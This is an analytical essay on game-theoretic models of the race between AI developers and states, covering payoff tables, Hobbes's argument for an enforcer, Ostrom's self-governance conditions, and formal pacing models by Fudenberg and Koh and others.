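# Institutions that make cooperation between AI developers stable: enforcement, liability, restrictions and international agreements

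## Why AI developers race, and what an institution can change

A few companies and two governments are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Each gains by moving faster than its rivals, but all may lose if everyone moves as fast as possible. Economists and political scientists know this pattern from arms races, pollution and overfishing. One remedy they study is an institution, meaning a lasting rule or body, with its means of enforcement, that changes what each party gains or loses by an action. Examples include a treaty with inspectors and a law that makes a company pay for the harm its product does. A public promise to be careful is not an institution in this sense if nothing enforces it.

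### The rivals and the stakes

In the United States, the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Elon Musk's AI company also competing. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced more than $53 billion of investment and a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant work). The American government describes AI development as a contest between nations. President Trump has declared that "America is going to win it," as quoted in *Please Don’t Win the AI Race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

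In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe the usual advantages to a company of being first: a larger share of the market, customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce chips, data and researchers. They concede that these advantages may be weak, since a latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. For governments, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, lists the benefits as influence over technical standards, diplomatic leverage and military advantage.

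A careful developer moves more slowly because it tests its systems at length, delays some releases and drops some projects, while a rival can spend the same money on going faster. When one company cuts its safety work, it becomes more likely to finish first and the others become less likely to, so they have a reason to cut theirs too. Askell and colleagues think this could continue until winning is barely worth anything to the winner.

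The possible losses from racing go well beyond lost profits. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state close to superintelligence might provoke a rival into attacking its data centres, lose control of its own system, or give a small group at home enough power to overthrow its democracy. They also argue that each of these dangers is made worse by the very assumption that people who want to race usually make, which is that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage.

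The heads of the companies know much of this. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Fudenberg and Koh also identify the obstacle: a firm has little reason to hold back if it expects its competitors to keep going at full speed.

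### Two developers and four outcomes

A small example shows why goodwill may not be enough. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to race, without knowing what the other will do. Racing means cutting safety work to develop as fast as possible. Careful developers still compete in research and sales, but they keep their safety work at an acceptable level. A payoff is a party's total gain or loss from one combination of choices. The numbers below are invented and have no unit. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

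| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| A races | 14, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B is careful, A gets 14 by racing and 10 by being careful. If B races, A gets 6 by racing and 4 by being careful. Racing is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists say that it *dominates*. B has the same choice, so both race and get 6 each, when they could have had 10 each by being careful.

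An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium in this table is for both developers to race. If both are careful, either can move from 10 to 14 by defecting, that is, by breaking a shared restraint for its own advantage. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. Even a sincere agreement between A and B to be careful would not remove the incentive to defect, because each could still get 14 instead of 10.

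The table shows two motives for racing. One is greed, since a developer gains 4 by racing against a careful rival (14 instead of 10). The other is fear, since a developer whose rival is racing loses 2 by not racing too (4 instead of 6). A developer with no wish to exploit anyone may still race out of fear, so removing only the greed motive still leaves a reason to race.

### What happens when the numbers change

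Suppose racing alone yields only 8, perhaps because a rushed system endangers its own maker. A developer should now be careful if its rival is careful, since 10 beats 8, but should still race if its rival races. Both careful and both racing are therefore equilibria, and both developers prefer the first. This game is called the stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. The developers can cooperate if they trust each other enough, and the payoffs in the table determine how much trust they need. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, care yields 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) and racing yields 8*p* + 6(1 − *p*), so care is better when *p* is above one half.

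Suppose the 14 is restored, but a race between two developers is so dangerous that it yields only 2 each. A developer still does better to race against a careful rival, but against a racing rival it does better to be careful and take 4. This game is called chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In equilibrium one developer races and the other gives way. Each wants to be the one who races, so each has a reason to commit to racing early and appear unwilling to back down. Trust does harm in this game because the surer A is that B will be careful, the more A expects to gain by racing.

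A less familiar case is deadlock, in which both sides prefer a race. The table becomes a deadlock if both racing yields 12 each. Each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is also a deadlock, since two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn only 1 each. But a disaster can wipe out an unsafe player's total. Over the whole game, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent, the unsafe pair does worse than the safe pair, and the game as a whole becomes a dilemma.

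Penalties also change the payoffs. Suppose any developer that races is certain to be penalized. A penalty above 4 outweighs both the greed and the fear, so care becomes the dominant strategy. A penalty between 2 and 4 outweighs only the fear. Racing against another racer is then worse than giving way, but racing alone is still better than mutual care, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of chicken. A penalty below 2 leaves racing dominant and only lowers the racers' payoffs.

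| Version | Change to the table | Best answer to a careful rival | Best answer to a racing rival | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | none | race (14 against 10) | race (6 against 4) | both race |
| Stag hunt | racing alone yields 8 | care (10 against 8) | race (6 against 4) | both careful, or both race |
| Chicken | both racing yields 2 each | race (14 against 10) | care (4 against 2) | one races, one is careful |
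| Deadlock | both racing yields 12 each | race (14 against 10) | race (12 against 4) | both race, and prefer it |
| Penalty of 3 | racing yields 11 alone, 3 together | race (11 against 10) | care (4 against 3) | one races, one is careful |
| Penalty of 5 | racing yields 9 alone, 1 together | care (10 against 9) | care (4 against 1) | both careful |

### Which game describes AI

People disagree about whether a state or developer does better by defecting whatever the others do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control around superintelligence would be "extremely unstable", because a state that broke the limit could quickly gain a decisive lead. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is no guide, because a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the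 same act. He added that the loser would have nothing left to retaliate with. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, ranks AI as harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons. Its argument rests on five conditions for a coordination failure, and one of them is that defecting is always the better choice. The conclusion therefore depends on showing that this disputed condition holds.

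*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes both Aschenbrenner and Ash, responds with a short calculation. It assigns a value of 0 to neither side building, *W* to winning and −*D* to a disaster, and supposes that the winner loses control of its AI with probability *q*. Racing against a careful rival is then worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)*W* is larger than *qD*, which means *q* must be below *W*/(*W* + *D*). Above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 50 per cent, close to Ash's figure, if disaster is as bad as victory is good, and 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both publicly put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

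The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose. I think this answers only half of Aschenbrenner's worry.

When defeat would be worse, a careful side loses more if its rival races, so it needs more trust in its rival before care is the better choice. Another difficulty, raised by a reader of the post, is that a leader who expects superintelligence to end death from ageing may value victory far more than the post assumes, which raises the level of trust needed.

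Katzke and Futerman also see a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their text.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. They therefore claim that checks on a treaty could work even if they were far from perfect. This claim depends on states sharing Katzke and Futerman's view of the danger.

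Formal models of the race mostly agree that higher risk favors cooperation. Abraham and colleagues find a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from speeding up alone exceeds the shared harm expected from a risky system, and a game with a stable cooperative outcome when it does not. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that racing is the only outcome when risk is low and is ruled out when risk is high. There is less support for treating the race as a game of chicken. Abraham and colleagues consider this unrealistic within their model, but they assume that a second racer adds no danger beyond that created by the first, and they acknowledge that dropping this assumption would change the game.

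Cooperation in the stag hunt also requires both developers to see the danger. Suppose A thinks the risk is small and values racing alone at 14, while B thinks it is large and values racing alone at 8. A will race whatever B does. B would cooperate if A did, but its best response to A's racing is to race too, so they end up with 6 each.

### Four ways to change the game

An institution can reduce what developers gain from racing, penalize it, make their choices visible, or protect those who are careful. This list condenses older work. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that states cooperate more readily when they gain little by exploiting others, lose little by being exploited, and expect each other to cooperate. Askell and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AI companies.

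Lowering the gain means bringing the 14 below 10. Rivals might do this by agreeing to share the profits of whichever system comes first. Raising the 10 enough has the same effect, as when customers pay more for a system they know to be safe. Either change removes the greed but leaves the fear, so the game becomes a stag hunt, in which the developers still need to trust each other.

Fines and liability raise the cost of racing. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also profit from speed, have not abandoned safety because regulation, lawsuits and lost customers make failure expensive. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and no company can pay for a catastrophe. In the prisoner's dilemma, the penalty must exceed 4 to make care the best choice whatever other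 developers do, while in the stag hunt it need only exceed 2. Developers must also expect the penalty to be enforced, since one that expects to escape a penalty of 8 half the time will treat it as a penalty of 4.

Inspections and reporting rules make developers' choices visible. This changes what each developer believes about the others but not the payoffs. That can be enough to secure cooperation in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where racing is the better choice even against a rival who is certain to be careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, these measures help only if someone can act on what they reveal, either by imposing a penalty or, if the game is repeated, by withdrawing cooperation in the next round. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a cheat can build a larger lead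 before its rival responds.

An institution can protect careful developers by raising the payoff of 4 that they get when a rival races, for example by guaranteeing them access to the winner's technology. In the stag hunt, raising this payoff above 6 makes care the dominant strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same protection turns the game into chicken, because developers no longer fear being careful while a rival races but are still tempted to race against a careful rival. The protection therefore has to be combined with a smaller prize or a penalty for racing.

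Askell and colleagues point out that anything that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. A cautious designer would therefore plan for the prisoner's dilemma, the harder game. That usually means penalties, which require an enforcer, a third party able to punish those who break a rule. A government can enforce rules on companies in its own territory, but no third party can enforce them on the United States and China.

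## Hobbes's argument for an enforcer, applied to companies and to states

The classic argument for an enforcer comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* (1651) in Paris while civil war divided England. In chapters 13 to 17, he asks how people would live if no power could make them keep rules, and concludes that they would need to create such a power. Some steps of this argument fit states well but AI companies badly.

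### The argument step by step

Hobbes begins chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, by claiming that people are roughly equal in power. He grants that some are stronger or quicker than others, but argues that nobody is strong enough to be safe, since the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want something they cannot share become enemies.

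Hobbes then names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (an old word for distrust) makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack for reputation. Competition and diffidence correspond to greed and fear in the two-developer game. The game's payoffs don't include glory, though a company or a president may want to be first for its own sake.

Hobbes argues that distrust gives even a modest person a reason to strike first, which he calls "anticipation". Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Anyone who only defended against them would not survive for long, so people who would have been content with little must build up power too. The result is a war "of every man, against every man". By war Hobbes means a period when people are inclined to fight, even if they are not fighting constantly, just as bad weather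 means a run of days inclined to rain rather than a shower or two.

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that a promise to stop fighting is not enough. If two enemies agree to disarm, one has to go first, with no assurance that the other will follow. Promises are too weak to restrain ambition and greed unless people fear the consequences of breaking them. Pride in keeping one's word could also work, but Hobbes thinks it is too rare to rely on, especially among people who pursue wealth or power. A company's voluntary safety promise depends largely on this kind of pride, along with some concern for reputation.

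Hobbes thinks some promises bind even without an enforcer. A prisoner of war released on a promise of ransom must pay it, and a weak prince who accepts a bad peace must keep it until some new cause for fear arises. A pact of mutual trust becomes void "upon any reasonable suspicion", but the suspicion must come from something that happens after the pact. Inspections that removed reasonable suspicion could therefore partly substitute for an enforcer.

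Hobbes concludes in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He argues that people should give all their power to one person or assembly that can punish whoever breaks the rules. Alliances are no substitute, because allies with no common ruler fall out once their shared enemy has gone. In chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he says the punishment must exceed the benefit that people expect from breaking their word. This is the same condition as requiring a penalty above 4 in the prisoner's dilemma.

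### The Fool's objection

Chapter 15 also contains the best-known objection to the argument, which Hobbes gives to a character called the Fool. The Fool accepts that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them, but he asks why reasonable people should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit them, especially when the gain would make them too powerful for anyone to punish.

Hobbes replies that a reckless act does not become reasonable because it happens to succeed. He adds that nobody can survive a state of war without allies, and that others will ally with a known covenant-breaker only by mistake, which nobody can count on. The Fool's hardest example is a rebel who seizes a throne. Hobbes answers that the rebel could not reasonably have expected to win, and that others learn from his success to try the same.

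The point about allies works well in ordinary business, where a company that cheats still needs partners, customers and staff the next year. It works less well for someone who expects to need no allies afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner's fear that a state could break an AI limit and quickly gain a decisive lead is a modern version of the Fool's case. Hobbes would have to rely on his claim that nobody can reasonably expect such a victory. That claim is fairly strong if the leader may lose control of its own system, or if a rival may attack before the system is finished. It is weak if the leader is right to expect neither.

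### The war of all, the trap and the sovereign

People use the word "Hobbesian" for three ideas. The first is the war of all against all, a condition in which no common power exists and greed, fear and pride all cause violence. The second is the sovereign, Hobbes's remedy for that war. The third is the Hobbesian trap, a narrower kind of conflict that neither side wants but in which each acts first because it fears the other will. Someone can believe that AI developers are in this trap without believing that only a sovereign can get them out.

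The standard illustration of this trap comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling noted that business partners are in the same position if each suspects the other of planning to run off with their joint money.

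Schelling then asked whether such fear feeds on itself when both sides calculate carefully. In an example from *The Strategy of Conflict*, each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0 if both attack, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack and −0.5 for suffering one. Each side also has some chance, known to both, of attacking irrationally or by accident. If that chance is 20 per cent on each side, both hold back. If it is above 50 per cent on even one side, both attack. In this model, fear either changes nothing or makes an attack certain, rather than growing by degrees.

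The model also implies that a side can gain by making itself less able to surprise its rival. If surprise attacks by either side succeed only half the time, the threshold rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy one for him, because otherwise they cannot do business. A leading AI developer might have the same reason to help its rivals inspect it.

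Fear can spread, however, when neither side knows how aggressive the other is. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, model this case. Suppose that attacking an unprepared rival brings a gain of 1 and that being caught unprepared costs 10. Each player also has a private cost of attacking, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 9. The one ninth of players with a cost below 1 attack whatever their rival does. The risk of meeting one of them makes attacking worthwhile for everyone with a cost below 2. Two ninths of players now attack, which makes attacking worthwhile for those with a cost below 3, and so on until everyone attacks.

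Players who would never attack can stop the fear from spreading. If costs range from 0 to 12 instead, players with a cost above 10 never attack, and the fear stops spreading at a cost of 4, so only a third of players attack. An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), applies this kind of reasoning to rivals who almost certainly prefer that neither acquires new weapons.

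Talk can help too, even when it binds nobody and lying carries no penalty. Baliga and Sjöström show that it can almost end the trap if players who would attack in any case are rare enough. Fairly tough players, who would fight only if their rival did, do best to send an aggressive message, because they then learn from the exchange what their rival will do. Nearly everyone who sends a peaceful message therefore means it, and these players can trust one another. The company heads were sending messages of this sort when they spoke up for pacing in September 2026. Such messages can calm rivals only if few people believe that one of the companies would race whatever the others did.

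### Companies live under a sovereign, and states do not

An American AI company is not in Hobbes's natural condition, because it already has the kind of enforcer he wanted. The government can fine it, let its victims sue it or order it to stop, and could do the same to every other company in the country. If it did, a company that was careful first would not be giving its rivals an advantage. The open question is whether the government will use these powers.

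One reason for doubt is that the two jobs Hobbes gives the sovereign, protecting people from foreigners and protecting them from one another, can conflict. A government that thinks it is racing China may decide that restraining its own companies would protect its people from one another but leave them less safe from China. The lack of an enforcer between states can therefore weaken enforcement within them. Governments may also let developers test their own models and decide whether the models are safe. Hobbes would have objected, since he held that no one is a fit arbitrator in his own cause.

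States fit the argument better, and Hobbes used them as evidence for it. He wrote in chapter 13 that sovereigns are always "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in neighbouring countries. But he said this does not cause the misery that individuals suffer without a ruler, because sovereigns protect the industry of their subjects. He did not argue for a sovereign over all states.

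That exception depends on the danger staying mostly at the frontier, so that people behind it can farm and trade. Nuclear weapons had already made this less likely. An AI system outside human control would make it less likely still, since it could harm people in every country, including those that never joined the race. Hobbes's own reasons favour a common power over states if the danger is that great, but if it is small, the armed standoff between states may be tolerable, as he thought it was in 1651.

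Rough equality is less certain between states when one of them leads in AI. Hobbes's premise requires only that each side can seriously hurt the other. A lagging state that has nuclear weapons or can sabotage data centres meets this requirement, however far behind its models are. If the leader's AI could block every form of retaliation, the lagging state would no longer meet it, and the argument for mutual restraint would no longer hold.

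Hobbes makes three further remarks that bear on a lead in AI. In chapter 14 he says that without a common power, people discover who is stronger only by fighting. A leader in AI may likewise not know whether its advantage is decisive. In chapter 15 he says that people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so others must treat them as equals even if they are not. A leader that wants an agreement may therefore have to accept the same limits as its rival, although it gives up more. In chapter 17 he says that when groups are small, a small addition to one side can decide the outcome and so encourages an attack. Two states and a few companies are a very small group, which suggests that they would find it easier to agree before any lead looks decisive than after.

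### The danger of the enforcer itself

John Locke objected in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that an enforcer strong enough to stop everyone may be more dangerous than the people it restrains. He thought it foolish to guard against polecats and foxes by accepting a lion. He argued that one ruler who commands a hundred thousand men is a worse threat than a hundred thousand men who each act alone. Locke still wanted a government, but one that ruled by settled laws, answered to a legislature and could be resisted if it betrayed the people's trust.

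AI could remove part of what made Locke's safeguards work. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems could replace many of these people and so let a small group seize power without their help. The objection is strongest against proposals to put all advanced AI development in a single international project, because the enforcer would then own the technology that makes an enforcer hard to resist.

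Hobbes answered in chapter 18 that the worst government does less harm than a civil war. He was comparing two extremes, and AI policy has options between them. The penalty in the two-developer game has to outweigh the gain from racing, but the body that imposes it needs no power over anything else. An inspectorate that could close a data centre, but whose decisions were subject to court review and which had no models of its own, would have far less power to abuse than Hobbes's sovereign, though a powerful state could also ignore it more easily.

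### Cooperation without a sovereign

Hobbes may also have underestimated what people can do without a ruler. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume discusses how rules about property arise. Each person notices that he does better by leaving others' goods alone as long as they leave his alone, so people adjust to each other without exchanging promises. As *Self-Interest and Social Order in Classical Liberalism* explains, Hume compared this to two men rowing a boat, each of whom pulls because he expects the other to pull.

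Rowers can see at once if the other stops, an advantage AI developers lack. The number of parties also matters. Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow but that a thousand could not, since each would try to leave the work to the rest. He concluded that large societies need governments. The number of leading AI developers is closer to two than to a thousand.

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod used the result to explain why soldiers in the trenches of the First World War often avoided killing the enemy unit opposite them. Each side expected to face the same men the next day and could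 retaliate if attacked. This amounts to a reply to the Fool, and it has the same weakness as Hobbes's reply, because someone who expects one betrayal to end the game has no reason to fear retaliation.

The most direct challenge to Hobbes is *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992), which rejects the assumption that people facing strong temptations can make credible commitments only if an outsider enforces them. An earlier version of the article points to fishers, irrigators and herders who have repeatedly organised themselves and enforced their own rules by watching one another and punishing those who broke them.

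In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom listed eight conditions, drawn from the cases in which such arrangements lasted. The table applies these conditions to AI.

| Ostrom's condition | AI companies in one country | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the group and the resource | Mostly met: few companies lead, though others can copy them | Partly met: two states lead, but others could join |
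| Rules that suit the circumstances and share costs fairly | Hard: a limit costs the leader most | Hard for the same reason |
| A say for members in making the rules | Possible | Possible |
| Monitoring | Weak, unless the government inspects | Weaker: each must admit the other's inspectors |
| Penalties that start small and rise | Possible through the government | Possible through trade measures |
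| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Courts exist but are slow | No court can compel both |
| Freedom to make their own rules | Doubtful under competition law | Met: no one stands above them |
| Small bodies nested within larger ones | Possible under national law | No larger body can enforce |

AI developers thus do best on the size and boundaries of the group and worst on monitoring. Some limits on AI are easier to check than others. A very large data centre, for example, is harder to hide than a new training method. Dasdan's view that verification is impossible for AI, which would rule out Ostrom's approach altogether, is therefore too strong as a general claim.

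Penalties that rise with each offence may be a more serious difficulty. A fishery can survive a few cheats, so its members can use a small fine to warn first offenders that they are being watched. But if a single breach of an AI limit could give one party a decisive lead, the others might never be able to impose a second penalty. Self-policing therefore works better for limits set well below that level, where a cheat would gain a few months' advantage and the others could still respond.

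## When rivals restrain themselves without an enforcer

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it even without an enforcer. Such an agreement can last even in a prisoner's dilemma if the parties meet again and can respond to what the other did. Economists and philosophers have also built models of AI development that add to the dilemma a danger that grows with speed and affects everyone. In these models, restraint depends mainly on how soon a developer would notice that its rival had cheated and how dangerous both believe racing to be.

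### Repetition and the price of secrecy

Suppose developers A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before. Each gets 10 if both are careful and 6 if both race. If only one races, it gets 14 and the other gets 4. Each developer is careful until the other races, and then races in every later round.

The discount factor, written δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is below 1 because people prefer to have money sooner and because the game may end before the next round. A developer that keeps the rule expects 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). One that cheats gets 14 once and 6 in every later round, which adds up to 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the rule is at least as good when

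δ ≥ (14 − 10)/(14 − 6) = 0.5.

The threat is credible, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

This calculation assumes that B sees the cheating after one round. If A can hide it for three rounds, A collects 14 three times before the punishment starts. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.79. If A can hide it for ten rounds, δ must be at least 0.93.

Suppose a round lasts three months. A developer discounts the future by only 3 per cent a round, but it also sees a one-in-five chance each round that a breakthrough will end the contest, so its discount factor is 0.97 × 0.8, or about 0.78. It would keep an agreement if rivals noticed cheating within three months, but not if they needed nine. Secrecy can therefore destroy an agreement that developers would otherwise have kept, even though the payoffs in the table haven't changed.

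Threatening to race forever is also dangerous, because one false alarm would end restraint permanently. The developers could instead agree to race for two rounds after a breach and then return to being careful. This rule requires δ + δ² ≥ 1, or a discount factor of at least about 0.62. If both sides know which round is the last, however, they will race in it. They then have no future restraint to protect in the round before, so they will race in that one too, and so on back to the first. Even without a known last round, repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because racing in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the developers are.

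### A race that happens only once

In the best-known early model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams compete only once to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. Enmity between the teams runs from 0, when a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, to 1, when it considers defeat as bad as disaster.

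In a simple case of the model, two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is one half. If both know both capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because if it chose a higher one, its rival could drop all precautions and overtake it. The average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster rises to two thirds. With five teams, the average gap between the top two shrinks to one sixth, and the chance of disaster rises to five sixths. Lower enmity makes the teams more careful. If enmity is 0.6 and neither of two teams knows any capability, both choose a safety level of 0.83.

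Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that more teams, more enmity between them and, to their surprise, more information about capabilities can make a disaster more likely. The conclusion about information relies partly on their assumption that the best-performing team always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) call this a strong assumption, and relaxing it changes the result.

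Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much of AI developers' speed comes from rivalry. In this model too, developers choose only once, when three companies each fix the share of their compute that goes to making models more capable. Following a published scenario, Gan assumes that racing companies would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes the best human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan finds that a common rule that maximized the companies' own joint payoff would lengthen this period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent.

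These outcomes differ because the companies compete for a commercial prize and because each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk, but removing it when companies already count the whole danger closes a smaller part. These figures are illustrative because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the companies race at the assumed speed. The result for a company that slows down alone is more useful here. Its rivals cannot reward restraint or punish a lack of it, and they slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than a common rule would bring.

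### Pacing behind a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that respond to each other continuously. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability, *A*, is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above, disaster can strike both firms at a rate, called the hazard, that stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

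Until then, firm *i* earns profit at the rate exp(α*Aᵢ* − β*Aⱼ*), where *j* is its rival. The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and the discount rate *r* is 0.4, all per year. A year of racing then adds one unit of capability, which raises a firm's own profit by 65 per cent and cuts its rival's by 26 per cent. Suppose also that the hazard is a constant *h* everywhere above the threshold, and that both firms start exactly at the threshold.

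If both pace, they advance at speed 0.5 and face no danger. Profits grow by 0.1 a year, so future profits are worth 1/(0.4 − 0.1), or 3.33, times current annual profit. If both race, profits grow by 0.2 a year but the hazard *h* is added to the discount rate, so future profits are worth 1/(0.2 + *h*) times current annual profit. Pacing is better once *h* exceeds 0.1, roughly a 10 per cent chance of disaster in each year of racing.

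In the two-developer table, mutual care was better than mutual racing, but each developer could still gain by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in their model, permanent joint pacing from the threshold is an equilibrium exactly when it is worth at least as much as joint racing. Each firm immediately sees its rival speed up and can match it, so a firm that cheats never builds a lead and ends up with the payoff from joint racing.

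Racing can remain an equilibrium too. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs:

- Below a hazard of (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.1 in the example, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.25 in the example, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not, because a firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that never does.

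If the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount. Between the cutoffs, the game is a stag hunt.

| Hazard per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Equilibrium | Longest pause both would accept | Longest hidden lead time that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.00 | 3.33 | racing | none | none |
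| 0.10 | 3.33 | 3.33 | racing or pacing | none | none |
| 0.15 | 2.86 | 3.33 | racing or pacing | 8 months | 15 months |
| 0.20 | 2.50 | 3.33 | racing or pacing | 14 months | 39 months |
| 0.30 | 2.00 | 3.33 | pacing | 21 months | any |

The column on pauses matters because capability may already be ahead of safety when the firms start. They must then stop and wait for safety to catch up, while the danger from existing models continues. At a hazard of 0.15, they will wait up to about eight months. If catching up would take longer, they race, even though they would have paced forever had they started on the threshold. This gives them a reason to agree early, before capability gets too far ahead. Amodei's call for pacing describes the less favourable case, since it assumes that safety work has to catch up.

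Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.1 and 0.25 to 0.05 and 0.125. Firms that pace can then grow almost as fast as firms that race, so they give up less by pacing. But Fudenberg and Koh also show that when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, a racing equilibrium can survive even if safety improves almost as fast as capability.

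Patience helps sustain restraint when the hazard grows during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later years. When the hazard is constant, patience has no effect on the cutoffs, unlike in the repeated dilemma, where cooperation depended on it. The difference arises because rivals here see cheating at once, so a cheater has no early gain to weigh against later losses.

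Self-interested cooperation between firms may also fail to make development safe. Fudenberg and Koh describe cases in which both firms earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. These firms care only about their own profits and ignore harm to everyone else. Firms that took this harm into account would restrain themselves more readily.

### Hidden models and slow news

Companies often have internal models that outsiders cannot see. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, and rivals learn of the capability only when it is deployed. In their example, a firm that races in secret gains a lead of half a unit of capability for each year of lag, and keeps that lead after its rival begins to race.

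The last column of the table gives the longest lag at which pacing still holds. Where pacing is only slightly better than racing, it fails at almost any lag. At a hazard of 0.12, for instance, the limit is between five and six months. Patience now matters even when the hazard is constant. At a hazard of 0.15, lowering the discount rate from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the limit from 15 months to 22. Above the upper cutoff, pacing holds at any lag because the hidden lead is not worth the danger.

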